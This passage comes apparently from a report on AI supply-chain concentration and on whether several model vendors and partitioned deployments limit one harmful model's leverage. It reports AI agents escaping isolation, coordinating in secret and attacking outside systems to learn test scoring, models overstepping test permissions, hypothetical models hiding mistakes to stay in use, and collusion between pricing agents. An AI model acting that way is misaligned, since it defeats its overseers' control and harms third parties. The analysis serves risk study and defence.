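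On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many companies that relied on them. Amazon said two automated programs had interfered with each other while updating an address record and left it empty, so other software could not find a database that many Amazon services use. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours in all. The monitoring service Downdetector received over 17 million reports of trouble with more than 3,500 companies.

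These companies had little in common except their host. They included the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Lloyds Bank in Britain. The AI search service Perplexity also went down. Its subscribers can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that choice didn't help them while Perplexity was offline.

On 18 November 2025, the rival AI services ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, although neither model had a fault. Both relied on Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for about a fifth of websites, and Cloudflare had distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed its software. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours. Cloudflare also depends on suppliers, and in June that year some of its services failed because they relied on storage in Google's cloud.

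A hostile controller could do more than these accidents did. A cloud company can close a customer's account immediately, and a vendor with no capacity elsewhere would go offline. The cloud company also controls machines on which models process unencrypted requests. Specialised hardware can keep data encrypted while a chip works on it, but the customer must then trust the chip's designer.

### Chips and the factories that make them

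Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest came from chips designed by Google and Amazon. The supply of AI chips is therefore concentrated, but there are real alternatives to Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from all three companies.

Many competing AI chips depend on the same suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC earned 71 per cent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and it makes a larger share of the most advanced chips. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that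 AI chips need.

An earthquake or a blockade that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would interrupt the supply of new chips to every large AI vendor. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Models already running would continue to run, because installed chips keep working after the factory closes.

If chips contained hidden controls, whoever had access to those controls could in theory also use them as leverage. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its products had any "kill switch" or back door, and nobody has published evidence of one.

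### One government's law

The US government has authority over the three largest clouds, Nvidia and the three largest model vendors. It could therefore send an order like the one of June 2026 to a cloud company that hosts several vendors.

American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, which lets the US government restrict what TSMC sells to China. ASML is subject to Dutch law, but the Dutch government restricted its sales to China after American pressure. A buyer who chooses a French AI vendor avoids direct American orders about the model but may still depend on American companies for cloud computing and chips.

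Governments other than the supplier's own can also use this shared dependence. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court.

### National systems built on foreign parts

Synergy estimates that European cloud companies have only about 15 per cent of their home market. Products sold as "sovereign" differ in how separate they are from American companies. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and separate systems, but its parent company is American. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software on machines under French control. The American government would find it harder to order S3NS to disconnect a customer than to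 order Amazon to do so, though it might stop Google from supplying updates to S3NS.

Ownership also affects who can demand data. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He replied under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

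European models depend on the same chips as American ones. When Mistral announced its own computing service in June 2025, it planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Europe's fastest supercomputer, Jupiter in Germany, also uses Nvidia chips, about 24,000 of them. A French model on French servers can run day to day without American companies, but expanding its computing capacity requires more of their chips.

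China has replaced more of the stack. Its vendors, clouds and some of its chip designers are domestic, but they still depend on foreign suppliers. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, but when the research firm TechInsights took some of Huawei's chips apart in 2025, it found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, can make advanced chips, but it relies on older ASML machines to do so.

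### Whether a lower layer gives more time

Supporters of national systems can reply that partial independence still helps, because a threat at a lower layer takes longer to hurt. The reply holds up much better for some layers than for others:

| Layer | What happens if the supplier withdraws | What a hostile supplier could read or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Hosted routers stop at once; installed copies keep working | Requests, answers and the keys to every vendor |
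| Hosted model | Stops at once | Everything sent to that model |
| Cloud | Stops at once unless there is capacity elsewhere | Potentially everything on its machines |
| Chips | Installed chips keep working, but the supply of new ones stops | Little, unless the chips have hidden controls |
| Chip factories | Deliveries fall over the following months | Little, unless a factory could alter designs unnoticed |

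Two American measures show the difference in speed. The order of June 2026 reached Anthropic's customers in under five hours. A rule published in January 2025 would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 members of the EU. It gave companies 120 days to comply, and two days before that deadline a new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. European data centres kept all the chips they had already installed.

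But the extra time is limited. Suppose a European vendor can buy no more chips, a tenth of those it has fail each year, and its rivals double their computing power annually. If both start with 100 units, the vendor has 90 to its rivals' 200 after one year and 73 to their 800 after three. It can keep serving its existing models to a slowly shrinking number of users, and a customer who uses them only to read claims might hardly notice a difference. But it can no longer train models that compete with the best.

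China's experience supports the reply. The United States has restricted China's access to the best AI chips since October 2022, yet Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models. The restrictions also cost the supplier sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, which left more customers for Huawei. But China had stocks of foreign chips, gaps in the rules to exploit and a large industry of its own. Europe would have much less to fall back on if its access to chips were restricted.

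Installed equipment isn't always safe from its supplier either. ASML's machines need regular servicing, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could disable the ones in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. If AI chips could ever be disabled remotely too, they would belong with hosted models in the table.

A system that depends on several foreign suppliers can be stopped as quickly as the fastest of them can cut it off. A European model that runs in an American company's cloud can stop within minutes, however long its chips would have lasted. Moving the model to a European cloud is therefore worth doing even if every chip in that cloud comes from Nvidia, while replacing the chips before moving the model would gain almost nothing.

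### How to trace shared suppliers

An organisation can look for these dependencies without mapping the whole industry. The British insurer from the earlier example, with one main model and one standby, could take these steps:

1. List the supplier of each model at every layer: the router, the vendor, the base model, the cloud and its region, network services such as Cloudflare, the sign-in system and the chips. Beside each, write the country whose government can give it orders, including the country of any parent company.
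2. Ask the vendors who their own suppliers are. Many already publish a list of the companies that handle customers' data.
3. Mark every name and country that appears under both models. For each one, estimate how soon the insurer would lose both models if that supplier withdrew, and note what the supplier can read or alter.
4. Test the answers. During a planned exercise, block the router or the main cloud account for an hour and see whether the standby still handles claims. This may expose a dependency that nobody listed, such as a password system in the blocked cloud.
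5. Separate the suppliers that could do the most harm soonest. The insurer could connect to its standby directly, keep that key on a different machine and choose a standby in another cloud. It can do nothing about TSMC, but it can extend the life of servers it already owns.
6. Repeat the exercise when a supplier changes owner, host or base model.

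## Whether using several models would limit the leverage of any one

Suppose the insurer has separated its suppliers as far as it can, but its main model turns out to pursue aims the insurer would reject. The model might steer claimants towards the vendor's other products or hide its mistakes to stay in use. Such aims could come from a fault in training, from the vendor or from an intruder who altered the model. A second model makes the first easier to switch off, which weakens leverage from withdrawal. It does less to weaken leverage from access, and sometimes makes the problem worse.

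### Switching a model off

A model has leverage from withdrawal when stopping it would seriously harm its users. The leverage is the gap between what users can do with the model and what they can do without it, which is also how Clayton and colleagues measure a hegemon's power. Nobody has to make a threat, because if stopping the model would be ruinous, users will put up with behaviour they would otherwise investigate.

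In the earlier example, losing the main model would cost the insurer £2.4 million without a standby, and £196,000 with a standby that covers all its claims. Suppose staff notice some odd decisions, and a harmful model would do £10 million of damage if left running. Stopping the model saves money on average if the chance that it is harmful is greater than the cost of stopping it divided by the damage. The insurer should therefore wait until it is 24 per cent sure the model is harmful if it has no standby, but only 2 per cent sure if it has one.

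Early evidence of a hidden fault in a model is usually weak, so most pauses for safety reasons will be false alarms. An organisation can accept those false alarms if it has a standby model, but without one it may not act at all.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to stop work quickly when its security staff noticed suspicious data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Presumably few people outside the institute depended on those runs. The Pentagon, by contrast, took about seven months to replace Claude, and could not have paused it for a week just because it suspected a problem.

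The standby model must not have the same fault as the one it replaces. An older model from the same vendor is the most convenient substitute, as Opus 4.8 was in June 2026, but the vendor may have trained it on much of the same data with the same methods. It is therefore a poor defence against a flaw in the vendor's training, though it is a good one against an order that applies to only one model.

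A standby that works for one customer may also fail if all customers need it at once. Suppose a regulator suspends a model whose vendor has 40 per cent of the market, roughly Anthropic's share in Menlo Ventures' estimate. If all its customers move to the other vendors on the same day, those vendors need two-thirds more capacity. They are unlikely to have that much idle, so some customers would get slow service or none. A regulator who expects this may hesitate to suspend the model, even if each customer has a standby contract.

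### When one model is far ahead

Suppose a drug company's research earns 100 with the best model and 95 with the second best. Switching to the second best would cost the company 5, which is the best model's leverage over it. If the best model improves until the company earns 300 with it, while the second best still brings in 95, that leverage rises to 205, or 41 times as much. A company that stops using the best model while its competitors continue also falls behind them.

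The gap in ability between open models and the best models is probably small for most users today, since Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by four months. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a much larger gap.

*AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. If AGI sped up technical progress enough, the first project to build it could for a time determine what happened to the world. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its model's weights, but that would be its own choice. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is. Contracts with four other vendors would then offer very little protection, because none of them would sell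 anything comparable.

### Ten systems and five model families

Switching a model off doesn't undo what it has already read or altered. To limit that, an organisation has to restrict how much any one model can reach, which is the purpose of partition.

Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI system for scheduling and drug orders. Suppose also that any model has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and that a harmful model takes control of every system it runs. If one model runs all ten systems, the hospitals have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of all ten and otherwise lose none, which is an average loss of half a system.

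Now suppose the group uses five model families, each running two hospitals, and each family has its own independent 5 per cent chance of being harmful. The average loss is still half a system, since 5 × 0.05 × 2 is 0.5. But the chance that at least one family is harmful, which would cost the group at least two hospitals, is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The chance of losing all ten falls to 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. Partition replaces a small chance of a total loss with a much larger chance of a limited one.

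Whether this is a good exchange depends on how harm grows with the number of systems lost. If two of the ten hospitals lose their systems, ambulances can take patients to the other eight, but if all ten do, patients have nowhere to go. The tenth loss therefore does far more harm than the first. A simple way to represent this is to set harm equal to the square of the number lost, so that losing two scores 4 and losing ten scores 100. The expected harm is then 5 with one model and 1.2 with five families.

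Some harms require only one breach. If every hospital's system can open the whole group's patient register, a single harmful model can copy all of it. Partition then raises the chance of such a breach from 5 per cent with one model to 22.6 per cent with five families. Partition could protect patients' privacy only if the group divided the register as well as the work.

These figures assume that the families go wrong independently. Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as a poisoned source of training data, has a chance c of making all five harmful together. To keep the comparison fair, each family's total risk stays at 5 per cent, so its chance of becoming harmful on its own falls to (0.05 − c)/(1 − c).

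| | One model | Five families, nothing in common | Five families, c = 1% | Five families, c = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems lost on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of losing any | 5% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Chance of losing more than two | 5% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 5% | 0.00003% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number lost | 5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

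A common cause with a 1 per cent chance of occurring makes a total loss about 32,000 times as likely as it would be if the families had no common cause of failure. If the common cause accounts for half of each family's risk, about half of the benefit on the last line is lost. Where one breach is enough to cause the harm, a common cause also makes partition less harmful, because the bad outcomes happen together more often.

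Nobody knows the right value of c. In the table, a value of 1 per cent gives a correlation of 0.19 between any two families, and 2.5 per cent gives 0.49. Spiro found correlations near 0.8 between the forecasting errors of different vendors' models, but nobody has shown that harmful aims are as closely correlated. Shared clouds and routing software add another common cause, since an intruder there could reach several families at once.

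### Whether different models could work together

The table treats two harmful families as if they were one model running four hospitals, which is right only if they cooperate. If they don't, neither controls more than two hospitals, and one might expose the other. If models from all five families could cooperate easily, partition would be worth much less than the table suggests.

Eric Drexler, who proposed in 2022 that AI systems should check one another, had made the underlying argument earlier. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, maintained that people could get trustworthy answers from very capable systems without trusting any one of them. A later essay that adapts this part of the book-length report, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, sets out the conditions that make collusion easy or hard:

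| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it |
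| They all know these circumstances | They don't know them |

Drexler argues that the practices in the right-hand column take little extra effort. An organisation that wants good answers will naturally ask several different systems for proposals, have others look for mistakes, and give each one only the information it needs. He concedes that this takes some care, because several copies of one model will respond in the same way and may have to count as a single source.

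Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks relying on several models would fail if the systems were sufficiently capable. If twenty systems far smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, he thinks it rash to assume that people could stop them from cooperating. The systems might not even need to communicate. Each could reason about the others' code or likely thinking, and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People could not take part, because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

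Yudkowsky also does not think that different aims would stop the systems from cooperating. Two models with unrelated aims can still divide whatever they gain, and half of it may serve each model's aims better than being switched off would. They would have nothing to share only if their aims were exact opposites, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone using present training methods could produce two such models.

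Drexler replied that a critic needs something close to a proof, rather than general claims about clever entities, to dismiss a promising approach. He also disputed the picture of twenty minds with lasting aims, because he thinks a system can do a particular task extremely well without having any aims beyond it.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the systems would decide independently. Suppose a plot succeeds only if every member keeps quiet, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, a plot among two systems stays secret 81 per cent of the time, one among ten 35 per cent and one among twenty 12 per cent. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, it stays secret 90 per cent of the time however many there are. Those who side with Yudkowsky expect very capable systems to decide alike whoever built them, because they would all have found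 the same best way to reason.

The two men disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that people could probably keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but doubts that those systems could do anything important enough to protect the world from the stronger ones that would follow. Drexler thinks they could, by doing limited work such as engineering design and testing defences. For an organisation choosing models today, their agreement about preventing cooperation is more relevant than their main dispute. That dispute is about systems that don't exist, and no experiment on present models can settle it.

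### What pricing experiments found

Economists have studied a mild kind of coordination among current models called tacit collusion, in which models that set prices for competing sellers keep those prices high without agreeing to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how high the prices went.

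In Fish and colleagues' market, as in most of this research, every seller used the same kind of model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed four models, the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Four sellers, each run by one model, set prices for 200 rounds. They could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. If all four competed fully, each would charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 per round, compared with about 2.05 and 0.20 if they acted as a monopoly. Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price, since cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn it 0.34 and push each rival down to 0.08.

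Lee measured how much of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of it, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost business.

Mixing two models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than markets run entirely by one of the models in the mix, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled near it. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one seller from each of the four vendors was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs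 of the same model.

Adding a second vendor therefore might not prevent coordination. The choice of vendor mattered at least as much as the number of vendors. But one result fits Drexler's claim that an unwilling member can spoil a plot. When two of the four sellers were GPT models, prices never settled.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mostly used versions of one open model, DeepSeek-R1. They varied how far ahead each seller was told to look, how much market data it had, and how many sellers there were.

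| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both told to plan far ahead | 22% |
| One told to plan far ahead, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in aims and information weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect, and so did adding sellers beyond three. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices stayed high. On this evidence, two systems built on the same model but given different goals and data may coordinate less than two vendors' models given the same goal and data.

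The experiments only indirectly test what the hospital group needs to know. Each agent was following instructions to make money for its seller, and none had to deceive its own user. The set-up also makes collusion easier, because sellers meet repeatedly and can see what the others did. But Lee's study used the cheapest models available, and stronger ones may coordinate better.

### Agents that coordinated without permission

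Stronger models have since coordinated outside an economic game. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that assesses advanced AI, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

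A share of 700 in 1,200 makes the agents look more divided than they were. Wijk and colleagues report that on the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then in contact with one another were taking part. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these tests never joined the discussion.

The agents also divided up work and achieved things that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own task to produce information for the rest. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, after many of them had received impossible tasks. The investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

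This is strong evidence that many copies of a model can coordinate on something their operator never approved, but we can infer very little from it about models from different vendors. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, explains that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Almost every condition in Drexler's left-hand column was present. The agents had similar origins and the same aim, they could communicate freely, and the attack could go ahead without all of them taking part.

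Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although the researchers say it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

The incident still shows that partition can fail. OpenAI had divided the work among agents that were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way around this. Running ten systems with ten copies of one model and forbidding the copies to communicate does not really separate the systems if the copies respond alike and the barrier between them lets messages through.

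Later that month, AISI set seven models from more than one vendor the same kind of security challenge in 122 runs. In ten runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The most serious attempt, to put malicious code into a public software project, failed because a person refused to approve it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

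The rates are 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are less reliable than they look. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. It left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The evidence also does not show that one vendor's model worked with another's. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

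Even so, the tests suggest that models from different vendors can differ widely in how often they overstep, which complicates the case for partition. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital group knew one family had a 3 per cent chance of being harmful and another 21 per cent. If the safer one ran all ten systems, the group would lose 0.3 systems on average. If each ran five, it would lose 1.2. Splitting the systems would reduce the chance of losing all ten from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent, provided the two risks were independent, but it would quadruple the average loss.

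Splitting work among several models is therefore most useful when nobody knows which one is dangerous. A group with good evidence that one model is safer should give it most of the work, and all of the work where a single breach would be enough to cause the harm. It might still use a second model family in a few hospitals, so that no single fault could affect every system.

### One developer or many

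Customers can choose between models only if several companies build them, and some people think that having several developers is dangerous. Competing developers may hurry and neglect safety, and each additional developer increases the chance that one of them will be careless.

If one disastrous model is enough to ruin everybody, having more developers increases the danger. Suppose each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of releasing such a model. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If competition makes each of them less careful and raises its own risk to 3 per cent, the total rises to 14.1 per cent. The hospital group has the same problem with the patient register.

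Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the proposal to merge the leading Western efforts into one. Forethought agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but thinks the gain may be small, because governments could restrain the race through regulation instead and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to sell safer products.

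In the example, these benefits would have to be very large to offset the risk from the extra developers. Five developers are as safe as one only if each has a risk of about 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the single project's. Competition might achieve that in some industries, but it is a lot to expect. The calculation assumes that the single project would be as careful as an average competitor, but it may be more or less careful. Forethought suspects that merging Western projects would make China speed up its own, which might intensify the race with China.

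The two sides also disagree about theft. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help in guarding them. But it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks, so Forethought is unsure whether the project's model would be safer from thieves. Critics answer that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people would know the secrets and could leak them.

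Forethought prefers several developers mainly because a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would face little pressure to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI than in a competitive market. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

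Forethought fears that, in the worst case, this would help a small group seize power permanently. The group could keep the most advanced systems for itself. It could also give a model a secret loyalty by covertly training it to serve one person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover this. In a market with several developers, a government agency that distrusted one company's model could at least use a different one, or have another company's experts examine the model it distrusted.

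A merged project could have rules against all this, such as letting other companies sell access to its models or limiting its lobbying and its ties to the government. Forethought doubts the rules would last, because they would be a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive. The hegemon's promise of restraint in Clayton and colleagues' model has the same weakness.

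Forethought presents this as a rough research note. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It holds more firmly that nobody should be confident that a single project would be better.

Whether it is safer to have few AI developers or several depends on which disaster is more likely. If one careless developer could do irreparable damage by releasing one model, there should be few developers. If the greater danger is that somebody gains control over most of what everyone depends on, there should be several, because that makes such control harder to gain. Both dangers are real, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

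Customers have only a little influence over the outcome. A hospital group that divides its work among five existing vendors creates no new developer, so it adds nothing to the race immediately. Over time, though, the money that many such customers spend on their second and third choices helps keep those companies in business. That spending pays for the backups that make a suspect model easy to switch off, but it also supports an additional developer that might one day be careless.
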